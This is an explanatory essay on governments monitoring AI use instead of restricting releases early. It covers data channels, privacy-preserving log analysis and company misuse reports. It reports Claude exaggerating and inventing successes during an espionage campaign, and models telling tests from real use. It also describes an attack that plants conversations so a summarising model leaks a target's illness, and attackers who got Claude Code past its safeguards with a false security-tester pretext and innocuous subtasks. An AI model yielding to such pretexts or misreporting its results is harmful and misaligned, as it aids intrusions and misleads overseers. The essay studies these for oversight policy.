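# Government observation of AI in use as an alternative to early release restrictions

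## What does it mean to observe AI before restricting its release?

Government observation of AI in use means a public body studies what an AI model can do, how people use it and what effects that use has. Some people want this to supplement rules about which models companies may release and when, while others want it to replace those rules, at least at first. Much of the disagreement is about how much officials should know before they stop a release, and how much harm is tolerable while they find out.

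Suppose a company tells a government that in a month it will release to customers a model that finds software flaws faster than most specialists can. A hospital could use the model to find and fix holes in its own network, and a criminal group could use it to break in through the same holes. The official has some test results and the company's assurances, but she doesn't know whether the hospital or the criminals will act faster. She can hold the model back, which also keeps it from the hospital, or allow the release and watch how people use it. The White House faced roughly this choice in May 2026 over Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Miami Herald's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that one advocacy group advised screening advanced models for security threats before their public release and withholding government contracts from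 those that failed.

### The terms

A release makes a model available to people outside the company that built it. Usually the company keeps the model on its own computers and customers send requests to it, as they do with ChatGPT. The company may instead publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. A government can still ban the model from some devices, but copies elsewhere would keep running. For example, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill before the US Congress, the China FIREWALL Act of 2026, that would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices.

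A release restriction is a government rule or order that delays, limits or forbids a release. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November 2026, would create one by requiring developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before releasing them. A company's decision to hold back its own model doesn't count, because the company can reverse it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to such voluntary pauses when they renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November 2026, according to Grande (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

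The model the official is considering is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. To find out how well it serves either, she can order a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, before or after release. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST evaluated more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that they performed markedly better for some demographic groups than for others. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) cite that evaluation as an example of what governments should do continuously.

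Deployment data is information about a model in use, such as where companies have built it in, what people do with it, and what effects follow. A simple example is the number of documented accidents. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists this among the things worth measuring, along with the loss of skill among people who come to rely on AI. The loss of skill is a second-order effect, one that arises from how people and institutions respond to the technology. No test of the model would reveal it, because the change takes place in the users.

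### Three claims that people run together

Someone who argues for observation may mean that governments should observe AI, that they should observe it before restricting it, or that observation makes early restriction unnecessary. These claims need very different amounts of support.

Someone who thinks governments should observe AI need only believe that better information leads to better decisions and is worth what it costs. Someone who thinks governments should observe AI before restricting it must also believe that the harm done in the meantime will be bearable, and that the government will still be able to act once it has the evidence. Someone who thinks early restriction is unnecessary must believe both of these things about every model a company might release, including the most dangerous.

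Someone can therefore consistently want close observation and reject the rest. An official may insist on approving each powerful model in advance and still want deployment data, so she can find what her tests missed and correct her approvals. Another official may want to watch first while expecting to restrict some models later.

A government can also observe a model before its release without restricting it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models, the most capable of their time, for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing.

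### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published their paper in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They start from the problem that companies had put face recognition, video manipulation and recommendation systems into wide use, and governments had repeatedly learned of the consequences late. Officials gathered information by convening experts when a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark consider too slow and haphazard. Yet the AI field publishes a steady stream of papers, code and test scores, which governments could track as they already track inflation and road traffic.

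Their proposal separates measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to detect changes. For example, in 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial face recognition systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM changed its system in response. That audit measured the systems once, but developers keep updating them, and a system that meets a standard may fail it months later.

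Whittlestone and Clark ask governments to monitor two broad areas. The first is systems already in use, including whether they are biased or unreliable, whether they have dual-use capabilities, what harm they have caused and which economic tasks they have taken over. The second is capabilities still in development, which governments can track through research papers, scores on standard tests, and the computing power and data used in training. Within this second area, they suggest choosing particular fields, such as medical diagnosis or software that attacks and defends other software, and judging how mature the technology is. If offensive uses were developing much faster than defensive ones, a government could fund defence. This gives officials a useful option besides blocking a model or allowing its release.

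In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark explain that they expect governments to analyse what is commercially available and to see no more of a company's information than an ordinary customer would. They make an exception for confidential exchanges with industry about emerging security threats. Companies hold most usage data, the record of what users ask of a model and what it does, on their own servers. A public body would therefore need more access to study this data than the paper proposed.

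The paper closes by predicting that if governments do not build this capacity, companies will deploy systems that surprise policymakers, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and private interests will pay for measurement that suits them. Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute repeated the warning about hasty legislation. To show how dependent governments had become on what companies chose to disclose, it noted that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

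Whittlestone and Clark's warning is about rules made in haste after a deployment that nobody in government saw coming. Restrictions imposed before release are also made with little evidence, but the paper does not argue against them. Its remedy is for governments to know more, and to know it sooner. It does not address whether a well-informed government should then hold a model back. Whittlestone and Clark expect monitoring to speed up regulation. They suggest that earlier attention to computer vision could have led to audits before deployment, and they want better measures partly so that the conformity assessments in the EU's planned AI law would be meaningful. They also hope for tools with a lighter touch than regulation, which opponents of strict rules can fairly cite.

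### The Collingridge dilemma

Whittlestone and Clark trace the pacing problem to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the technology policy scholar David Collingridge. Collingridge reasoned that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that the effects exist or are coming, and are able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

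*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) works through Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today people know the effects but can do little about them quickly. Other technologies have developed around the car, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups that have an interest in keeping a technology also come to obstruct its control.

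The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI, called the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so developers' pre-release tests could miss a dangerous capability. But at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, which gives some idea of how disruptive a late change would be. Several companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards.

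The dilemma alone doesn't favour either restricting early or waiting, because both have drawbacks. Collingridge thought errors unavoidable and advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can undo at small expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that the many scholars who cite him rarely engage with this answer in depth.

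Observation can help a government discover that a release was a mistake, but it does not help reverse the release. That depends on how the model was released. A company can withdraw or alter a model that runs on its own machines, although customers who have built on it will complain. It cannot do so once the weights are published, however good the monitoring. Restrictions can also be mistaken, and a delay that lapses after 30 days is easier to correct than a permanent licensing regime with its own staff and clientele.

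Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much of it to buy. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because no one had thought of it or had the means to do it. A government observing AI has the same difficulty, because it must decide what to look for before it knows what will go wrong. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car of 1990, for example, was new, but people could forecast its effects far better than those of the first cars. Whittlestone and Clark support this view, pointing out that the AI systems that surprised governments had spent well over a decade in research. That is a good reason to start observing before release, but it is less certain how much foresight this would give for frontier models, given what Bengio and colleagues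 report about the tests.

### Approve first, observe first, or combine the two

Supporters of approval before release want a public body to examine a powerful model before anyone outside the company can use it. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill that would give the testing to the Department of Energy and fine violators by the day. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*,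 Congress had passed no such requirement by late November 2026, although the United States had restricted some new models that summer by other means.

A government that observes first allows a model to be released, collects evidence and acts on what it finds. The United States took this approach in 2024, when it chose to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. Reporting requirements also fit this approach. Tam notes that since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

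Some designs combine the two, with some scrutiny before release and some after. The United States has a voluntary version, under which OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to let the government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Australia plans a compulsory one. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that companies offering frontier models there would have to allow independent evaluation and notify it rapidly of incidents, and that a new regulator would enforce both duties. According to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet published draft legislation or said which models the rules will cover. The announced duties do not require companies to wait for the evaluation's result before releasing a model.

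## What would a government collect, and how?

Other organizations hold most of the information a government would want about AI in use. Companies know who buys their models and what users type into them, while employers, hospitals and police forces are often the first to learn what goes wrong. The official deciding about the flaw-finding model has little more than some test results. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the evidence she lacks into three kinds, according to who in the supply chain holds it.

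### Four kinds of information

Integration and usage data show which companies build a model into their products, and which industries and regions use it most. The model's host, the company whose computers run it, usually has this information. The host may be the model's developer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, or another firm, as Microsoft is for Mistral's model Mistral Large. If hosts reported how much each industry uses their models, a government could see whether most hospitals relied on the same model to defend their networks, so that one fault would affect them all. It could not tell from these figures what the hospitals ask the model to do, or whether the model's advice is any good.

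Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product, and the company that makes the product usually holds it. Duolingo, for example, receives what learners type into Duolingo Max, a language course that runs on GPT-4. The company hosting the model processes the same text, but its customers expect it to keep that text private. The official could learn from this information how many people use a model to look for software flaws, and how often the model then uses other tools, such as a web browser. She would have trouble telling defenders from attackers, since a hospital technician and a burglar may make the same request in the same words. She also wouldn't know what either did with the answer.

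Information on impacts and incidents covers accidents, near misses and wider changes, such as those in employment, and nobody holds all of it. A hospital that discovers a break-in to its network may not know that the intruder used AI, let alone which model. Incident data can show that harm occurred without showing what caused it.

Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three kinds of data. If usage data showed that many employers screened job applications with the same few systems, and complaints of discrimination came from those employers, officials would know which systems to investigate. Linking records is hard because they must share details such as the model's version and the date, and a hospital's incident log may contain neither.

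Capability evaluations are a fourth kind of information, which officials can produce themselves without accessing anyone's conversations. They have to keep testing a model after release, partly because users attach new tools that may extend its abilities. But testers find only the problems they think to look for, and a test that shows a model can write an attack doesn't show that anyone is using it to do so.

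Open-weight models are easier for a government to evaluate but harder to observe in use. Officials can download the weights and test them for as long as they need. If people run the model on rented cloud servers, the cloud company has some usage data, but if they run it on their own machines, there is no central record for the government to request.

### Ways of getting it

The simplest method is to ask companies to volunteer information. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues think AI companies could supply similar data. But companies on good terms with the government would supply the most, which could leave officials with an overly favorable view of the industry.

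Surveys let a government collect data on AI use without relying on developers. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses whether they use AI. A survey can also reach people who run open-weight models at home. However, respondents forget things, and a business may not know which model is inside the software it buys.

A registry would list the models and the companies responsible for them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models file an entry before deployment and confirm or update it twice a year. The entry would record the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security protections, the results of any evaluations, and how the developer monitors it after release. The government would keep this information confidential where necessary and fine companies a percentage of their turnover if they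 failed to register. The EU's chemicals law sets a precedent by making suppliers register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

The proposed registry requires no licence and sets no mandatory safety standard, so it would delay a release only by the time needed to complete the entry. But McKernon and colleagues would also bar businesses from using unregistered models. An opponent of licensing could reasonably worry about that rule, because if a later government gained the power to refuse entries, registration would become a form of licensing.

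A government can use compulsory information requests to get answers from companies that would rather not give them. Britain's statistics office can already require businesses to complete certain surveys. But such a power doesn't help officials who don't know what to ask for, because a company can answer a vague question truthfully and reveal almost nothing. Compulsory incident reports have a related weakness, because the company must first notice the incident and decide that it qualifies. If a government published how many cases of misuse each company found, the company that looked hardest would appear to have the most.

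Outside researchers can ask questions that neither officials nor companies have thought of. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates frontier models) designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each and received only aggregated results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but it had no other say in the findings.

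Anthropic still controlled much of the research. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it chose research groups it already knew, left out all business customers and made the final decision about which results to share. It altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups of conversations in each study, telling the researchers why each time, and dropped one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading results. The partnerships began in February 2026 and the first findings appeared in August. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive, and is unsure how far it can expand it.

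Roughly, the channels compare as follows.

| Channel | Coverage | Speed | How easily a company can select what it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | Companies that agree | Fast once a relationship exists | Very easily |
| Surveys | Businesses and individuals, including users of open-weight models | Months, faster when regular | Hardly at all, though respondents make mistakes |
| Registry | Models above a set threshold | At release, then twice a year | With some effort, since the developer writes the entry |
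| Compulsory request | Every company within the law's reach | Weeks or months | With difficulty if the question is precise |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone notices and connects to AI | Days after discovery | Fairly easily, by reading the definition narrowly |
| Researcher access | Products and customers the company includes | About six months in Anthropic's pilot | Fairly easily, by choosing the researchers and the data |

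A government starting from nothing would do well to begin with the registry. Officials can't send a compulsory request to a company they have never heard of, or trace an incident to a model that isn't on any list.

### How to study conversations without reading them

Whichever of these channels they use, officials would still have to decide what to do about the conversations themselves. The conversations contain the best evidence of how people use AI, but there are far too many for anyone to read, and users may not want them read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to avoid both problems by having AI models read the conversations instead. Suppose a clinic manager asks a chatbot whether her booking software has a known security flaw. Clio would handle her conversation in five steps.

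1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as its topic and language. Its instructions are to omit private details, so it might write "checking booking software for a security flaw".
2. Another program converts that summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups, and the manager's lands among other questions about software flaws.
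3. Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts. Counting accounts matters because one talkative user could otherwise make up a whole group.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description could identify a person or a small organisation.

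Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings, which an analyst studying usage can browse. The analyst sees each group's description and size, but never the manager's words.

To test Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is unlikely to stop a government from asking for such an analysis. The accuracy figure applies only to topics, and Anthropic warns that nobody validated Clio on judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. It also warns that Clio's descriptions tend to make conversations sound worse than they were, partly because the instructions to the model favour naming harmful behaviour clearly.

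### Stronger guarantees, and an attack on weaker ones

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues considered a mathematical guarantee of privacy but thought it would be difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. Six months later, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google found a way to provide one (*Urania*, 2025).

They used differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a published result. Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with the clinic manager's conversation in the data and once without. For every possible result, the guarantee requires that

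probability with her conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The number ε, known as the privacy budget, sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.04, her conversation can make a result at most about 4 per cent more likely, leaving δ aside. If ε is 25, it can make a result 72 billion times more likely, which is hardly a limit at all.

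Urania achieves this by adding random noise at several points. It adds noise to the centres and sizes of the groups, and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A final model writes the description from the most common keywords alone. That model never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so it has no private details to reveal even if it fails to follow its instructions. These protections also remove some topics from the results.

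Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how weak Clio's protection is. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this by attacking their own copy of Clio. They planted conversations designed to end up in the same group as a target's and to make the summarising model reveal that person's illness. The targets were artificial, and the attacker knew each one's age, gender and one symptom. With 1,000 conversations in the data and the most vulnerable set of models, the attack confidently extracted the illness from 65 per cent of targets. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, it succeeded for 2 per cent, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. When the researchers ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 descriptions that had given away an illness, it rejected none.

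One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz, also helped create Urania, so he has a stake in the comparison. But the attack also worked on Urania at very loose privacy settings. At an ε of 50, it was still reliable against one set of models. At an ε of 25, at most about half of the attack's answers were right.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It announces the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when to do it or what the researchers were asking. In August 2026 the company also reported that privacy specialists at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify users from its published results without success. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the specialists worked from finished results and so never tested planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances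 might know a study's design in advance. I think this reply has more force against a government than against Anthropic, because a statistics office that published its definitions and collected data every month would show attackers both what it was measuring and when.

Formal guarantees have since become more practical. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They still obtained about 800 groups with a reported total ε of at most 0.04.

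Groups are awkward for official statistics, though, because an office usually wants to break down one category by another, such as security requests by industry. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions an analyst wants to answer and classifies each conversation under several headings. It then releases an artificial table with roughly the same patterns as the real data but no real person's row. When an AI model used such tables to answer factual questions about a public set of conversations, its accuracy was an average of 12.7 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method.

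Rare categories of use are still hard to detect, because their counts can fall below the threshold that protects privacy. Chen and colleagues partly compensate by having a model suggest categories that are probably missing. But differential privacy is designed to keep any single conversation from visibly affecting the results, and a lone user planning an attack may have only one conversation. These methods can show a government that a kind of use is growing, but they are unsuited to catching that user.

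### A worked example: counting security requests

Suppose a statistics office asks three companies how many security-related requests they received last month. The first runs a public chatbot and reports 400,000. The second sells businesses access to its model and reports 90,000. The third sells a coding agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, and reports 6 million. The first company counted messages, the second counted whole conversations, and the third counted every step its agent took, so the figures can't be added together or even ranked.

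The office therefore needs one unit, such as a conversation or an agent's complete task, and the total number of these so that it can calculate a rate. It also needs to define which requests to count. "A request to find, explain, repair or exploit a weakness in software or a network" would include the clinic manager's question and exclude questions about door locks. Companies should label what the user asked for, not the user's motive, which they can't observe. They should count requests that the model refused, but report them separately. They should also include business customers, because otherwise the hospitals that the official cares about would not be counted.

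Clio's groups would be a poor basis for these figures. Anthropic says that two runs on the same data produce different groups, and that each conversation goes into only one group although about a tenth cover several topics. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. The office should allow more than one label per conversation and include a "none of these" label, so that the model doesn't have to assign a security issue to conversations that have none.

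Even when companies use identical definitions, their classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose the chatbot company and the agent company each handle a million conversations, 10,000 of which concern security, and each company's classifier finds 9,000 of those. The chatbot company's classifier also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990,000, while the agent company's flags 0.2 per cent. The chatbot company would report 18,900 security conversations and the agent company 10,980, although both had the same number.

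The office can correct for this if it knows the error rates. Where N is the number of conversations, s the share of real cases the classifier finds and f the share of other conversations it wrongly flags,

true count = (reported count − f × N) ÷ (s − f)

For the chatbot company this gives (18,900 − 10,000) ÷ 0.89 = 10,000. To learn s and f, the office could make every company run its classifier on the same set of labelled test conversations, but that helps only if the test resembles real use. Anthropic had its research partners try out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. An auditor would therefore also have to check a random sample of real conversations, perhaps from users who had agreed to it. The auditor should also confirm that the company classified all its traffic,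 or a fair sample, and didn't leave out a product with embarrassing results.

Minimum group sizes also need care, because they can hide activity spread across several companies. Google's image study dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, while OpenAI, according to Annamalai and colleagues, publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Suppose the office adopts a minimum of 100 accounts, and 40 accounts at each of three companies ask for help breaking into a particular kind of hospital equipment. Each company would withhold its figure, and the office would see nothing, even though the total of 120 exceeds the minimum. To prevent this, the companies would have to combine their figures before anyone applied the minimum, either through a body they all trust or with encryption that reveals only the sum.

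Readers can also recover a suppressed figure by subtraction. If a table covers 100 conversations and shows 70 in one category and 29 in another, anyone can work out that the hidden category contains one. To prevent this, the office would have to hide a second figure or round the total.

If the companies add noise, they should all use the same privacy budget and set it for the year. With a monthly ε of 0.5, a person with one conversation in each month's data could reach a total ε of 6 by December, enough to make some result about 400 times more likely than if their conversations had been left out. Someone who used the chatbot every day would be more exposed, because Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, not all of a person's conversations together.

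### The surveillance objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, marriages and legal troubles. A company that misuses this information can embarrass people or sell to them, but a state can also prosecute them, refuse them benefits or deport them. Someone who believes officials might see a conversation may decide not to ask about a symptom or a political idea, which is a loss even if no official ever looks. Stein and colleagues, who favour monitoring, call analysing chat logs the most privacy-sensitive policy they discuss.

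Defenders of monitoring usually reply that the government would receive only aggregates. This is a good answer for much of what officials want, because use by industry, refused requests and account closures are all counts. But aggregation protects individuals better than it protects groups. Anthropic does not consider it a privacy harm to learn something about a large, anonymous population, which makes sense for research. But a government that learned that many people in one district ask how to obtain a banned medicine could send police there without identifying a single user. Aggregates can also prompt a search for individuals. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, and then banned them. A government could use the same method to trace a pattern to the people behind it.

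Another reply is to have someone other than the government hold the data. This could be an independent institution, although that would create another copy of the logs that thieves could steal or courts could demand. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a technical alternative that Google already uses. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. Only those programs can obtain the keys, and they run inside sealed hardware that even its operator can't look into. Analysts receive totals with noise added. Google publishes the programs' code and records the permitted uses in a public log, so outsiders can check what happens to the data. The same design could help the statistics office confirm that all three companies ran the agreed classifier.

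Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware can still leak clues through, for example, timing and patterns of memory use. They also assume that the chip's manufacturer does not conspire with the operator, but a government has more ways than a company to press a manufacturer for help. The design protects old data well because a new program can't unlock a record unless it is on the list attached to that record. The design can't stop a government from demanding a longer list for future records, but the public log would expose the change and give people a chance to object.

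A statute could address that danger directly by forbidding the statistics office to pass anything to the police, tax or immigration authorities, and by making it a crime to try to identify a user. Such a law would deter most officials, but a later parliament could repeal it or add an exception for emergencies, and breaches would be hard to detect. This is a strong reason for the office to collect only counts, so that it has no conversations to hand over. The companies would still hold the logs, and investigators with a warrant could ask for them whether or not the office existed. Monitoring would make that exposure worse if the government required companies to keep conversations they would otherwise have deleted, so that it could check the monthly figures.

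## What has the study of AI in use revealed?

Most evidence about AI in use comes from companies that studied their own logs and chose to publish the results. The main exception is a survey of American businesses by the US Census Bureau. By observing a model's use after release, an official could learn some things from this kind of evidence that she couldn't have learned by testing the model first, though in at least one important case a better test would probably have worked too.

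### What people ask for

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with its model, Claude. The earlier editions each relied on about a week of conversations, such as the week from 5 to 12 February for the March 2026 edition. By the June edition, Anthropic (2026) was sampling conversations every day, using the kind of private log analysis described above, and could see changes that lasted only hours. On 14 April, the day before American tax returns were due, people brought up tax eight times as often as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends.

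The June findings on how much people leave to the model would be more useful to the official. Anthropic used a classifier to rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. People who wanted a blog post or article typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products, but gave a single instruction in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Across all kinds of output, the average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of that gap arose because people left more to Claude on the same tasks.

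Claude Code users run the strongest models far more often, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the mid-range model Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. An evaluation of Sonnet alone wouldn't reveal this, because the difference lies in how closely people supervise it. However, a model produced the ratings, so they deserve less trust than a simple count.

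Anthropic also linked its logs to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, sampling up to 20 sessions from each. Those who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were about as likely as the others to report that they learn more with AI. This is weak evidence against the loss of skill that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted measured, because people are poor judges of skills they no longer practise. Anthropic doesn't rule out such a loss. The respondents were also an unusual group. About 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, which account for 4 per cent of American jobs, and only 12 per cent were women.

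A later study illustrates how someone who sees only usage logs could mistake the most common use of AI for the most important one. In November 2026, Anthropic released an analysis of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

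ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, and they use it for different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of consumer conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 per cent. Programming was a small share, whereas computing and mathematical work makes up roughly 30 per cent of Claude's use. The study runs from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by the end of that period. Early users were disproportionately men, but that gap narrowed sharply, and use grew faster in poorer countries.

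OpenAI controlled the data for the study. Its researchers wrote the paper with academics, including the Harvard economist David Deming, and used automated classifiers to sort the conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations and calls the study the most comprehensive of its kind. It also cites the spread of ChatGPT to support the company's belief that access to AI should be a basic right. Outside economists can't re-sort the same conversations to check the results, which may still be sound. The study also leaves out businesses that buy OpenAI's models.

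### What firms report

The Census Bureau gets its figures from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which it asks each business a few questions every 12 weeks for a year. Few businesses answer. During one period when the Bureau added supplementary questions, about 117,000 replied, roughly 10 per cent of those asked, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

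Until late 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". By that measure, adoption rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. In November the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to 17 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to firms that were already using AI in marketing, administration or finance but had not reported it under the old question.

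The change of wording therefore raised measured adoption by about 70 per cent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption under the old question had grown by 68 per cent in the year before the change. If a government had written a rule to take effect when 15 per cent of firms used AI, the new wording would have triggered it. But the Bureau publishes its questions, so economists could see the cause at once and discount the jump.

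The share of firms using AI has changed little since then. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. Most of these firms used it in three or fewer parts of the business.

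Allen cites a survey of individuals that gives a higher figure, with about 41 per cent reporting that they used generative AI for work in November 2025. The two surveys measure different things, and large firms employ more people than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also confirms that some employees use AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it. A ban or a sudden fault would affect those employees too, and their employers might not know it.

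### How companies have caught misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Over the next ten days, it investigated the operation's extent and banned accounts as it found them. It attributed the operation to GTG-1002, its label for a group working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes attempts on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps.

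The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A filter that checked requests one at a time would have flagged little, and Anthropic caught the group only because the activity went on for so long.

Testers couldn't have learned before release that a capable group would organise a whole campaign around the model, or how soon. They could have tried the same pretext and established that the model could find and exploit flaws, and Anthropic says it had expected such abilities to keep improving. Use also showed that Claude often exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which made the model less dangerous than a test score might suggest.

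Anthropic didn't disclose when the campaign began. The investigation lasted ten days, but the intrusions may have started long before it. The company also didn't name any victims or publish technical traces that other security teams could look for on their own networks. It did notify the authorities and some of the affected organisations, which may have been able to check parts of its account, but everyone else has to rely on what Anthropic published.

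GTG-1002 was one case among many. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards or investigators had flagged for breaking its rules on cyber activity. When it studied these accounts, it found that technical skill no longer separated the high-risk users from the rest, but the ability to coordinate the model's work did. Without this finding, a government might have told companies to look for experts. The finding covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how many it missed.

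Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the methods of GTG-1002. Anthropic chose these cases because they were novel or notable and warns that they aren't typical, so they don't show how common such misuse is. Apart from one case of a rival copying a model's abilities, none involved the company's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. The extra safeguards on those models may have prevented other misuse, or Anthropic may have failed to detect it.

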